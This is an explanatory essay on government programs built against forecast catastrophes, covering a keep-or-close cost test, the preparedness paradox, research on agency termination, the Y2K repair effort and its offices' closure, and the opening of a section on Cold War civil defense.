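# Preparing for a forecast catastrophe and the institutions that preparation leaves behind

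## How to tell when a program has outlived its threat

An anticipatory program is one that a government sets up against a harm that experts have forecast but that has not yet occurred at the feared scale. Fallout shelters and pandemic vaccine stockpiles are examples. Officials who run such programs can rarely point to results. A fire brigade puts out fires every week, so a city can compare the brigade's budget with the damage it prevented. A shelter program may sit unused for forty years whether it is working as intended or was never needed.

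A government can close such a program once the danger has passed or the job is done, convert its staff, money or legal powers to new work, dismantle it early by ending it or letting it decay while the danger remains, or continue it unchanged. Continuing it unchanged is right if the danger persists but wasteful if it does not. A program has outlived its threat when the harm it is still likely to avert, its side benefits and the value of keeping the capacity together no longer justify its cost. Early dismantling is the opposite mistake and can be far more expensive, because the losses from the disaster may far exceed the budget saved.

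### The keep-or-close test

Keeping a program for another year is worthwhile if

p·L·e + B + V > C

where

- p is the chance that the disaster happens in a given year without the program;
- L is the loss if it does;
- e is the share of that loss that the program would avert, by preventing the disaster or by softening it;
- B is the yearly value of side benefits, such as civil defense crews who also help in floods;
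- V is option value, the worth of keeping a capacity that would be slow or costly to rebuild if the threat returned;
- C is the yearly cost, including burdens on firms and citizens that never appear in the budget.

Suppose the disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $500 billion, and the program would avert 20% of the loss. The expected loss is $500 million a year, so the program saves an expected $100 million a year. If it has no side benefits or option value, that is the most it can cost and still break even. If the probability halves, the break-even cost falls to $50 million a year. A well-run office that costs $80 million a year would then no longer be worth its cost, even if it worked as well as before.

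Most disputes about real programs are about p, the yearly chance of the catastrophe, and high estimates dominate when estimates are averaged. If one expert puts the chance at one in 500, another puts it at one in 10,000, and an official gives them equal weight, the average is about one in 950 and the break-even cost is $105 million. If the official stops believing the first expert, the break-even cost drops to $10 million. The case for a program can therefore depend almost entirely on whether a single high estimate deserves any credence.

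Defenders of any program can say that the threat might come back, so option value, V, is the term most open to abuse, and it helps to estimate it. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the danger rises tenfold, to one in 100, and that a new program would take five years to build. The country would forgo $1 billion in averted losses in each of those years, or $5 billion in all. V is then 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million a year. The program is worth the same amount at today's level of risk, so including V doubles the break-even cost to $200 million. If the government could rebuild in six months, V would be only $10 million. Where a small core of trained people and stored designs would preserve most of the capacity, V is a reason to keep that core but not to fund the rest of the program.

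A second reason to hesitate before closing an agency is that it is almost impossible to recreate the same one afterwards. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) models a politician who must decide when, if ever, to abolish an agency that may turn out to be incompetent or disobedient. Because she can't easily undo abolition, she waits until the agency's accumulated failures, measured against those of an average agency, outweigh the drawbacks of closing it by a margin. That margin is the value of learning more before she decides.

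### What a quiet outcome proves

Successful preparation prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed. This is called the preparedness paradox, and the Year 2000 computer repair is a familiar example. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox*, a blog post by the economist Alex Tabarrok, describes the effect on political credit: "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward." In Tabarrok's example, a critic had cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as exaggerated, although the harm was averted partly by the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut ozone-depleting chemicals.

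Politics aside, it is hard to infer from a quiet outcome whether a threat is real. Suppose a threat has a 50% chance of being real, and preparation works against a real threat 90% of the time. A quiet outcome then has a 90% chance if the threat is real and a 100% chance if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a quiet outcome lowers the probability that the threat is real only from 50% to about 47% (0.45 / 0.95).

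Now suppose that an unprepared group also has a quiet outcome, and that a real threat would have harmed such a group 80% of the time. That observation alone lowers belief in the threat from 50% to 0.10 / 0.60, or about 17%. It would take about fifteen independent quiet outcomes among prepared groups to lower it as much. People who forget that a group prepared treat its quiet outcome as if it had not, so they arrive at 17% when the evidence supports 47%.

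The program's defenders also claim too much when they offer the absence of disaster as proof of success. However good the preparation, a quiet outcome is never evidence that the threat was real, and here it lowers belief in the threat from 50% to 47%. What happened to people who didn't prepare is much better evidence, but they may have been less exposed in the first place, or protected by other people's preparation, as an unvaccinated family is in a vaccinated town. If that protection cuts the chance that a real threat harms them from 80% to 30%, a quiet outcome among them lowers belief in the threat only from 50% to about 41%.

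The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's "prevention paradox," which he set out formally in 1981, is that most cases of a disease can arise among people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many more of them. Most children with Down syndrome, for instance, have younger mothers, even though older mothers are at higher risk. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people used Rose's term for a different idea, the complaint that precautions had been pointless because the forecast spread did not occur. Day and Dennis, a marketing professor and a management consultant, use the similar phrase "the paradox of preparedness" for the habit of ignoring credible warnings whose timing is uncertain. Their example is a 2015 report that warned New Zealand's government and companies about supply chains in a pandemic but led to no noticeable change.

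### Learning from quiet years

Many threats could strike in any year, and officials learn about them slowly, from the years when nothing happens. The usual model is a Poisson process, in which rare events occur independently at a constant average rate. An observer who does not know the rate revises an estimate of it as time passes.

One simple way to do this is to express the starting opinion as a Gamma distribution with shape 1, a curve that spreads belief over the possible rates. If the starting estimate is one event in 20 years, the opinion counts as 20 years of observation, and each quiet year adds one more. After 20 quiet years the estimate is one in 40, and after 40 it is one in 60. If a single event had occurred during the first 20 years, the estimate at the end of them would still be one in 20. In the keep-or-close test, 20 quiet years therefore halve both p and the expected savings.

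That holds only if the quiet years were informative. If the program itself stops nine events in ten before anyone sees them, 20 quiet years amount to two years of unprotected exposure, and the estimate moves only from one in 20 to one in 22. The estimate also depends on the rate staying steady. A century of river levels is some guide to next year's flood, but quiet years early in the spread of a new technology are a poor guide to its later risks.

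Waiting for quiet years to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe is also very slow. Starting from one in 20, it would take nearly 1,000 years to reach one in 1,000. For events that have never happened, *Estimating the probability of events that have never occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) recommends statistical forecasting models that use data about related events, and applies this approach to the chance that one person's vote decides a US presidential election. A disaster program could similarly estimate the probability from near misses and partial failures, but this would require a sound theory of how a near miss grows into the full event, which nobody has for many forecast catastrophes.

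Carpenter and Lewis studied rare blunders and acts of disobedience by agencies, not the disasters that agencies guard against. When an agency is preparing for a forecast disaster, a quiet year reassures politicians that the agency is not prone to blunder, but it should also make them a little less sure that the threat is real. The agency can therefore become less likely to be abolished even as the case for its work weakens.

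In the model, an agency's risk of abolition starts at zero because politicians have learned nothing about it yet, climbs to a peak as they identify the worst agencies, and then declines. The data fit reasonably well. Among 398 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 227 of which had ended by the end of 1997, the risk peaked at about five years of age. It peaked again at 28 years, when few agencies remained in the sample. Carpenter and Lewis could not rule out a rival explanation, that agencies grow more expensive as they age and politicians close them when costs peak.

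### Entrenchment and mission creep

Entrenchment is the process by which staff, beneficiaries, budgets and legal hurdles make a program hard to end or change. It starts when people come to depend on the program. Employees build careers in it, contractors rely on its money, and legislators gain something to defend in their districts. Herbert Simon and colleagues observed in 1950 that every agency looks to legislators, clients and other interested groups for the power it needs to survive.

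Closing the program also costs money. Carpenter and Lewis list severance pay, relocation and job counseling for staff, payments to placate the agency's constituents, and other spending that supporters of a closure must concede to win votes. The savings can be small. In 1996, when Republicans in Congress wanted to abolish the Department of Energy, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, cited a Congressional Budget Office study of earlier abolition proposals. It estimated the saving at $3.5 million, the cost of the secretary's office and staff, because nearly all the department's tasks would have continued elsewhere. O'Leary was not a neutral source, but the problem extends beyond her department. Large deficits made US agencies less likely to be closed, because the costs of closure come early and the savings come late.

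Agencies based in statute are also harder to end, because ending them requires a vote of Congress. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that they faced about half the risk of termination of agencies based on executive action. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency as it was under divided government. A sunset clause ends a program on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the program's defenders must win a vote to keep it.

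Mission creep is the spread of a program's powers or resources to purposes it wasn't created for. Rare threats encourage it, because an agency waiting for a once-in-a-generation event has trained staff and idle equipment, and its managers look for related work. The new work brings new clients, who will defend the program for reasons unrelated to the original threat, so mission creep makes the program more entrenched. Washington Monthly described this pattern at the Federal Energy Administration, which the US government set up in late 1973 to manage the Arab oil embargo and expected to need for a couple of years. Once the goal had shifted from getting through the embargo to "energy independence", the agency's work had no natural end.

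Mission creep can also shorten a program's life. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, expanded into fields such as health care that many Republicans considered outside its charter. Democratic majorities overlooked this, but a new Republican majority abolished the office in 1995. The official reason was to save money, but Carpenter and Lewis count resentment of the expansion among the real motives.

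In the keep-or-close test, the value of a program's new work counts toward B, but only as much as it would if someone proposed that work from scratch. Openly converting a program to a new purpose forces people to discuss that value, which usually never happens when the purpose shifts gradually.

### How long agencies live

Many people have believed that agencies almost never die, which would be true if entrenchment always protected them. The Cato Institute's *Who said* traces Ronald Reagan's 1964 quip about bureaus and eternal life to Senator James Byrnes, who told the Senate in 1933 that "the nearest earthly approach to immortality is a bureau of the federal government."

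In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman gave the first figures to support the belief that government organizations rarely end. He found that 27 of the organizations inside US executive departments in 1923, about 15%, had disappeared by 1973. Lewis found nearly the opposite. He used the government's manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and 251 of them had ended by the end of 1997. That is 59%, although the article gives 62%.

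Most of the gap comes from how each man drew his sample. An agency founded in 1930 and abolished in 1940 appears in neither of Kaufman's two snapshots, so his method misses agencies that die young. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, traced 63 federal organizations from the early New Deal (1933 to 1936) and found that 54% lasted 12 years or less. Kaufman's count would have missed all of those. The agencies in his 1923 group were also largely old bodies performing core state functions, and he left out independent agencies, which may be more fragile than offices inside a cabinet department. Kaufman conceded that the selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

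Kaufman and Lewis also defined an organization's death differently. For Kaufman, an organization died only when the boundary around its group of people had vanished. Lewis counted a termination when an agency lost its name, location and function together, even if personnel and some tasks carried on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. In Lewis's account, governments often end agencies but rarely end their functions. This distinction matters more than the 59% figure in judging whether programs outlive their threats, because the 59% is a death rate for organizations. The rate for the tasks they performed must be a good deal lower, though Lewis did not measure it.

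His results also don't show that agencies end at the right time. A president from a different party than the one in office at an agency's creation raised its risk of termination by about 67%, and a complete swap of unified control from one party to the other raised it by 236%. The data don't record whether the agency's problem had gone away. Boin and colleagues find too many counterexamples to the simple idea that organizations end when their purpose becomes obsolete. One is the Federal Helium Reserve, created in the 1920s to supply a fleet of airships, which Congress moved to eliminate only in the mid-1990s.

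### Crises, voters and preparation

Even if most crisis agencies die, crises might still leave government permanently larger, as the economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). The state takes on new powers in a war or a depression. It gives up some of them afterward but does not return to its earlier path, partly because officials, interest groups and the public have grown used to the new arrangement. The next crisis then starts from a higher level.

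The evidence from the New Deal is mixed. Its eight relief organizations lasted only about eight years on average, and a Democratic president and Congress abolished 83% of all the New Deal bodies that were terminated. But 16 of the 63 bodies still existed in 2007, including the Social Security Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Counting agencies cannot settle whether Higgs is right, because his claim is about the scope of government, and one surviving pension law may matter more than dozens of closed offices. War also complicates the count, since Lewis found that the risk of termination was about two and a half times higher in wartime, when presidents reorganize agencies to mobilize.

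Higgs wrote about crises that had happened, whereas an anticipatory program begins from a forecast and may never attract the public demand that sustains a wartime agency. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) gives reason to think this is a serious handicap. They combined election results, federal disaster spending and damage records for US counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, controlling for fixed differences between counties and for national swings in each year. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. They detected no gain from spending on preparedness.

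Yet preparedness spending did far more good. By their estimate, each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average, and the best project still unfunded would probably return somewhat less, but returns could fall a long way before preparedness cost more than it saved.

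It is less certain why voters behave this way. Healy and Malhotra found that even relief spending won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it funded collective purposes such as clearing debris. They found little evidence that short memories explained the pattern, since voters also failed to reward preparedness projects that began and finished within one presidential term. Voters may still be acting rationally. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2023) shows that events outside a politician's control can sway rational voters by changing what they are able to learn about the incumbent. By that reasoning, voters can judge an administration's competence from a relief effort, but they learn little about it from a levee that has not yet been tested by a flood. Politicians have the same incentive to favor relief over preparedness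 whether or not voters are rational.

Later research is less critical of the public. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study that traced opposition to a lack of information about what preparedness achieves compared with relief. The study also found that living through disasters did not by itself make people more willing to pay for preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of a 2022 study, concludes that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Stated support is a different measure from votes cast, so this does not overturn the county results. But legislators set the budgets, and if they believe that voters care mainly about relief, they have reason to underfund preparation whether or not they are right.

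## The Year 2000 computer fix

Politicians did prepare for the Year 2000 (Y2K) computer fault, despite any reasons they have to neglect such work. In 1998 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, warned that the fault would probably do significant economic harm in the short term. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and January 1, 2000, passed quietly, though people still disagree about how much of the work was needed. By the middle of that year the US government had closed the offices it had created to coordinate the work. Few such programs have ended so promptly.

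### The fault and its repair

Computer storage was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers recorded years with two digits, such as 95 for 1995. They continued to do so after storage prices fell, partly because new programs had to work with old data. This caused errors in calculations that spanned the turn of the century. A child born in 1995 turned five in 2000, but a program using two-digit years would compute 00 − 95 = −95. If it dropped the minus sign, it would treat the child as 95. Payroll software at Berlin's German Opera made this kind of error and denied some employees a family subsidy, according to Martyn Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). Thomas, a software engineer, led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K services in the 1990s.

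Comparisons between dates failed too. Card readers treated 00 as earlier than 97, so a new bank card could appear to have expired decades ago. Some programmers had also forgotten that 2000 was a leap year, and the clocks in some PCs and industrial controllers could not advance correctly from 1999 to 2000.

Repair began with an inventory, which was hard to compile. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. When Thomas addressed 60 IT directors from one large British group, none was confident they could rebuild the key software without introducing errors. Programmers had kept undocumented changes in their own directories and then left the company.

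Programmers could then replace a faulty system, expand its years to four digits, or use "windowing". Expansion was the most reliable fix, but it meant converting stored data and coordinating the change with every connected system. Windowing was cheaper because it left two digits in the data and added a rule for working out the century. With a window of 1920 to 2019, a program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The child's age then came out correctly as five, but a pensioner born in 1915 would seem to have a birth date 15 years in the future. Companies that exchanged data also had to agree on the same window, and a fixed window could not handle dates after its last year.

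Engineers usually tested a repair by setting the system's clock forward. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. No test could find every fault, so organizations also wrote contingency plans for working without their computers, often by going back to paper.

### A temporary organization

President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion by Executive Order 13073 in February 1998. John Koskinen chaired it, and each executive department sent a representative. Private companies owned most of the computers that mattered, so the Council worked mainly by persuasion. It set up more than 25 working groups for different sectors of the economy, and these groups formed partnerships with over 250 organizations, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office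 (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the federal government for Congress.

Federal agencies were under more direct pressure. They reported every quarter to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and a House subcommittee graded them in report cards. In May 1997, 21% of the major agencies' mission-critical systems were ready for 2000. By December 1999, the agencies reported that 99.9% were ready.

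In June 1999 Clinton added the Information Coordination Center, a command post for the days around the date change. The GAO official Joel Willemssen described how it worked to Congress in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). Agencies, states and industry groups reported at least twice a day whether their services were normal (green), reduced (yellow) or significantly reduced (red). The center had a small core staff, and federal agencies lent it officials for the busiest days.

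Companies had been reluctant to tell each other what they were finding because they worried about antitrust law and about being sued over what they said about a product's readiness. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 gave them limited legal protection. According to the Council, large telephone companies then offered to share information with smaller ones, and leaders of the electric power industry held regional conferences on faults and test methods. A second law, the Y2K Act of 1999, limited lawsuits over Year 2000 failures.

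### What it cost

The United States spent about $100 billion on the fix, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Worldwide totals are much less certain. News On 6's *Y2K Hubbub Largely Forgotten* gives about $200 billion, while Thomas gives $300 billion to $500 billion but calls this range "not well evidenced".

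The totals also depend on what counts as Y2K spending. Many companies replaced old systems and added new features at the same time. An accountant could charge the whole purchase to Y2K, or only the cost of buying the new system a few years early. Australia's official estimate of national spending was A$12 billion, but the federal government's program cost only A$544 million. The economist John Quiggin suspects that the national figure is too high, because the federal government was a large part of the economy and did the work more systematically than others.

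### The case for waiting

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), Quiggin argues that most of the money was wasted, as he had said in newspaper columns in 1999. He favored an intensive repair program for the few systems that had to run continuously and could not be allowed to fail. For everything else he recommended "fix on failure", repairing a system only after something goes wrong, as organizations do with most software bugs.

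Quiggin's technical argument was that computers had always been unreliable and that people had designed systems to allow for this. Railway crossing gates, for example, drop shut when the power fails. Date calculations were known to be error-prone, so a competent engineer would not let anything vital depend on them. Earlier leap years must have produced many wrong dates, yet none caused a failure serious enough to attract publicity. Quiggin was especially skeptical that embedded systems, the chips inside elevators, vehicles and factory equipment, would fail. Replacing a battery could reset such a chip's date, so a device that relied on the date would already have failed.

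He also points to people who prepared little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British advisory body told travelers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Nothing serious happened there or in Eastern Europe, which had largely ignored the problem. Small businesses and schools that had done little reopened in January with few difficulties. The US Small Business Administration had counted 1.5 million small firms that planned to wait until January 1, according to Cannabis Business Times' *Small Businesses Ignoring Y2K*.

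Quiggin thinks the evidence was decisive by mid-1999. Many organizations had already begun their 2000 financial year, so their accounting systems were handling dates in 2000. The consulting firm Gartner had forecast that 35% of failures would come during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero such failures, even if repairs stopped.

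Quiggin attributes the overspending to the way organizations assign blame. A manager who chose "fix on failure", which meant repairing systems only after they broke, would get little credit for the savings but would take the blame for any breakdown. A manager who overspent was safe, because he could always credit the repairs if January passed without trouble. The risk of lawsuits added to the pressure to spend, since a jury would have little sympathy for a company that had knowingly ignored a famous risk. Quiggin believes this helps explain why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries, whose legal systems rely more on such suits.

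Thomas's account supports part of this explanation, although he thinks the repairs were a success. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients to get their critical systems certified. Some suppliers exploited this demand by refusing to certify equipment they knew contained no clock, which forced customers to buy replacements. Stuart Umpleby, a management professor, reports that the manager of a large British project privately expected small effects but did not tell senior executives because he needed their support. The 1999 liability law came too late to change much of this, because most companies had aimed to finish their repairs by December 1998.

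### What the comparisons can show

Italy did prepare for Y2K. A United Nations-sponsored center estimated that Italy spent $2.5 billion on it in 1999 and the United States $34 billion, figures that Thomas reproduces. Using telephone lines as a proxy for the number of computers, Italy spent $97 per line and the United States about $195. The gap was probably wider over the whole repair period. If the United States spent $100 billion in total, or about $580 per line, and Italy spent almost nothing before 1999, Italy spent about a sixth as much per line. The comparison suggests that a rich country could get by on between a sixth and a half of what the United States spent per line, but it doesn't show what would have happened without any repairs.

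Italy also benefited from other countries' work. Suppliers corrected products they sold everywhere. Specialist firms built tools that found and repaired faulty dates automatically, and the cost of fixing a line of code in business software fell from $1 or $2 in 1996 to a few cents. The Senate committee adds that late starters did more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than observers had realized, and that many countries and organizations set their clocks back as a temporary measure.

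Quiggin replies that if late starters could rely on other people's work, Australia should have waited too. That may have been good advice for Australia, but not everyone could have waited, because somebody had to find the faults and build the tools. His more damaging objection to the official account is that governments had insisted that organizations check vast numbers of individual devices, and a patch written in California could not replace checking the chips in an Italian factory. If those chips worked anyway, much of the checking was unnecessary.

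The Senate committee's own evidence on embedded chips supports him. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of the chips would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. By then, officials also expected fewer problems. CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* reports that, after receiving the Council's last quarterly report, the president expected "no major national breakdowns."

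Quiggin reasonably concludes that fix on failure was working for most small businesses. The Council's final report, which Quiggin quotes, acknowledges that firms seldom report problems they fix quickly. Before the rollover, more than 70% of companies in surveys had already experienced Y2K faults, and the public had heard about almost none of them. But the experience of small firms is a poor guide to what banks should have done. A shop that loses its accounting program for a day can use a notebook, while a bank that processes millions of linked transactions has no such fallback.

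The absence of critical failures in 1999 is better evidence, but it cannot support an estimate of zero. If the expected number that year had been three, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, and Gartner's forecast would then have implied five or six in 2000. Many of the systems that handled 2000 dates in 1999 had also already been repaired, so their record is weak evidence about unrepaired ones. And some faults could not appear until a clock passed midnight on December 31. Quiggin's argument from 1999 therefore applies mainly to the repairs still to be done that year, and much less to the money that companies had already spent.

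### Faults found and failures missed

The direct evidence that repairs were needed is the faults engineers found in advance. In a 1998 test, operators of a Swedish nuclear plant set their computers' clocks to January 1, 2000, and the reactor shut down. Britain's Ministry of Defence discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. BP told its consultants that a single error they found on its oil platforms justified the whole Y2K program. Many of Thomas's examples come from press reports or his own colleagues, and as a former head of Y2K consulting he has an interest in the repairs being judged necessary. But the examples are hard to dismiss as a group, and several involve the kind of critical system that Quiggin agrees was worth repairing.

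Results from the food company Kraft show why people could draw different conclusions from the same facts. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 used dates, and 4% of those, or roughly three controllers, had faults. Testing all 832 was therefore worthwhile only if an unexpected failure would cost more than about 280 times as much as testing one controller. A failure might cost that much on a production line where undercooked food is a safety hazard, but not in an office fax machine. At the 0.001% failure rate that the Senate committee reported for embedded chips, a failure would have to cost 100,000 times as much as a test to justify testing.

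Faults that engineers missed give some idea of what the repairs prevented:

- A US military intelligence system could not process satellite data after the rollover and took until January 3 to recover fully. Thomas attributes this failure to a botched repair.
- Wind-shear warning systems failed at eight US airports, for between five minutes and just over two hours. They had no backup, and Willemssen notes that severe weather could have made the failure matter.
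- More than 7,000 small merchants had not installed an upgrade to their credit card software, although the vendor said it had warned them in February 1999. They generated over 470,000 duplicate charges.
- Medicare, the US health program for older people, paid at least $50 million to hospitals and nursing facilities a day late.

These failures were mostly small and brief, which supports Quiggin's argument. However, they occurred after a huge repair effort, with technicians standing by at almost every important site. Without the repairs, many more faults would have occurred at once, though no one has a good estimate of how many, and the same technicians could not have dealt with them all so quickly.

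Fix on failure also depends on somebody noticing the failure. From January 2000, a laboratory computer system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. As a result, more than 150 women received wrong Down syndrome screening results, and some who were at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Nobody discovered the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of affected babies, and by then it was too late to repair the harm.

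In an earlier case, a warning protected a plant that had done nothing to prepare. On December 31, 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, control software at an aluminum plant subtracted 366 from 366 and got zero. It could accept only positive numbers, so it shut the plant down and damaged equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about the failure in time to switch to manual control. Someone looking only at the Tasmanian plant might have concluded that the fault was harmless.

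The two sides are closer than their language suggests. In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, Quiggin agrees that repair was important and successful for large organizations with critical systems. He objects to applying the same standard to everyone, down to checking whether microwave ovens were compliant. One reader, who had written software for medical laboratories, replied that he had found faults that could have affected millions of patients, and thought the public panic had probably been necessary to get the money for repairs. The evidence fits the view that repairing critical software was worthwhile and inspecting ordinary devices mostly was not. Nobody knows how much of the $100 billion went to each, because neither the US nor the Australian government seriously evaluated the costs and benefits afterward.

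### Why the offices closed

The Senate's special committee disbanded on February 29, 2000, as its charter required. The Council stayed open to watch for leap-day problems and closed at the end of March, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). OMB dismantled the coordination center in May.

The fixed date made the center much easier to close. Once it had passed, officials could not argue that the threat remained, as the managers of a flood or pandemic program always can. The administration had also decided from the start to close the center after leap day. Critics could hold it to that plan, and in July 1999 Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the special committee, publicly asked whether a center used so briefly was worth $40 million to $50 million.

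The new offices also had few people with a reason to defend them. Most of the center's staff were on loan and had jobs to return to, so closing it required little of the severance and relocation spending that Carpenter and Lewis list among the costs of ending an agency. The Council had been created by executive order, which a president can withdraw without a vote in Congress. More than 90% of US spending on the fix had been outside the federal government. Companies had paid their own programmers and consultants, and that spending declined without any federal decision.

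Bureaucratic self-interest helped to end the Y2K program. Established agencies stood to gain from the center's closure. OMB had promised much of its equipment to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and the president's budget for the next year assumed the transfer, so FEMA would have had a shortfall if the center had stayed open. When Bennett tried to turn the Senate committee into a permanent one on technology, other committees resisted because they feared losing jurisdiction (Dorobek, 2000, *Security advocates find it tough to ride Y2K coattails*).

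### The attempt to save the coordination center

Several people wanted to keep the center after the date change and use it for cybersecurity. When Bennett questioned the cost in 1999, Koskinen and other officials assured senators that the center would also help the government prepare for cyberattacks, according to Government Executive's *Feds draw lessons for computer security from Y2K* (1999). In early 2000 Richard Clarke, the White House coordinator for infrastructure protection and counterterrorism, recommended making the center a base for restoring computer systems after an attack, and Bennett agreed.

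That February, attackers flooded several websites with traffic. AT&T, Cisco and KPMG, which had helped build the center, then offered to pay its operating costs for a year if the government would host it. *Y2K center closes; calls for IT security site go unheeded* (Britt and Dorobek, 2000) quotes an unnamed company official who complained that the government let time pass and then said it was too late.

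Sally Katzen of OMB gave two reasons for refusing to keep the Y2K center open. She said that Y2K was a single event at a known time, whereas cyberattacks were a different and harder problem. She also said that the center had succeeded because of the relationships between its members, which did not depend on a building or equipment. Koskinen agreed about the relationships, but critics replied that these would fade without a place to maintain them. The center's former director, Peter Kind, called the closure a missed "golden opportunity", according to Route Fifty's *Y2K center director calls its closing lost opportunity* (2000).

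Katzen was probably right about the equipment. The government had built the center in less than a year for about $50 million and could have done so again, so there was little value in keeping the room and its computers in case they were needed later. FEMA received equipment worth only about $4 million. The network of contacts would have taken longer to rebuild, but nobody tested whether a smaller, cheaper office could have preserved it.

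Demand for such a body continued. In August 2000 a technology trade association proposed an international security center modeled on the Y2K one, as Daté (2000) reported in *ITAA chief calls for cybersecurity facility modeled on Y2K center*. Ten years later Congress was considering a cybersecurity committee much like Koskinen's Council, according to Federal News Network's *Y2K offers lessons for cybersecurity* (2010). Koskinen thought Y2K offered useful lessons but noted that it had a specific timeline, while "cybersecurity will be with us forever."

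### What the repairs left behind

The most useful things the Y2K effort left behind were inside ordinary organizations. Koskinen said that no federal agency had a complete inventory of its computer systems before Y2K. Afterward many did, and by the time GAO reported in September 2000, the Department of Housing and Urban Development had used its records in several other projects. The State Department's contingency plans covered system failures from any cause. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that it was better prepared for several emergencies at once. GAO reported a year before the attacks of September 11, 2001, so its findings show that agencies had plans they could have used in that emergency, but not that they used them or that the plans worked.

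Information sharing continued after Y2K in a different form. By June 2000 the financial and telecommunications industries each had an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where companies could exchange warnings about attacks and weaknesses. These centers belonged to a federal infrastructure program that Clinton had begun in May 1998, so they were not simply a product of Y2K, but Clarke said the program was using the same partnership approach as the Y2K effort. Members of Congress also modeled a proposed cybersecurity law on the 1998 disclosure act.

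Agencies had kept their new records and methods, but the government no longer had one senior official concentrating on computer problems across all of them. GAO thought this was an important loss and urged Congress to consider creating a federal chief information officer. OMB objected that Y2K, with its fixed deadline, had been much simpler than computer security, where the threat keeps changing. It warned that the approach that had worked for Y2K might not be the best one for security.

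## Cold War civil defense in the United States, Germany and Switzerland

Unlike the Y2K offices, civil defense, the protection of civilians in wartime, had no known date after which nobody would need it. From the 1950s onward, the United States, West Germany and Switzerland prepared their people for nuclear attack. By the end of the Cold War, the United States had turned much of its program toward floods and storms. Germany gave up its public shelters in the 2000s, while Switzerland kept building them. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 revived the fear of attack in Europe, which makes it possible to assess how well each choice held up.

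### The American program

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the outbreak of the Korean War built support for civil defense in the United States. Roberts writes in *Disaster and the Politics of Intervention* that people came to believe Des Moines and Detroit were targets as well as New York. The Town of Newfields' *The History of Emergency Management* recounts that Congress passed the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950, which left most of the burden to the states and created the Federal Civil Defense Administration to guide them. Many Americans remember the agency for Bert the Turtle, the cartoon character who taught schoolchildren to "duck and cover".

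Congress never funded civil defense on the scale that officials wanted. In the agency's first year, the Truman administration asked for $403 million and got less than $32 million. The largest push came in July 1961, during a confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin, when President Kennedy created a new Office of Civil Defense and asked for $207 million. The money was mostly for finding space in existing buildings that would shield people from fallout, the radioactive dust that settles after a nuclear explosion. Workers were to mark these spaces and stock them with food and water. Ordinary basements were much cheaper than new bunkers but gave little protection against blast.

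By the time President Nixon took office in 1969, interest in civil defense had fallen far below its peak of the early 1960s. During the 1970s planners turned to evacuation, which they called "crisis relocation". If war seemed close, people would leave the cities for small towns, whose residents would house and feed them. This required little construction, but it depended on several days of warning and the cooperation of the host towns. An enemy might also take an evacuation as a sign that the United States was about to attack. In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed a seven-year, $4.2 billion program built around such plans. Congress provided much less, and some cities refused to take part.

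By then civil defense no longer had an agency of its own. In the late 1970s a disorganized group of federal bodies handled attacks and natural disasters and sometimes worked against each other, according to the Hoover Institution. State and local leaders demanded a single policy. In 1979 President Carter responded by creating the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which brought together more than 100 programs for disasters of all kinds.

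### How dual use worked

"Dual use" meant preparing for attacks and natural disasters with the same organizations, training and equipment. According to Roberts, managers whose responsibilities went beyond nuclear defense were already advocating it early in the Cold War.

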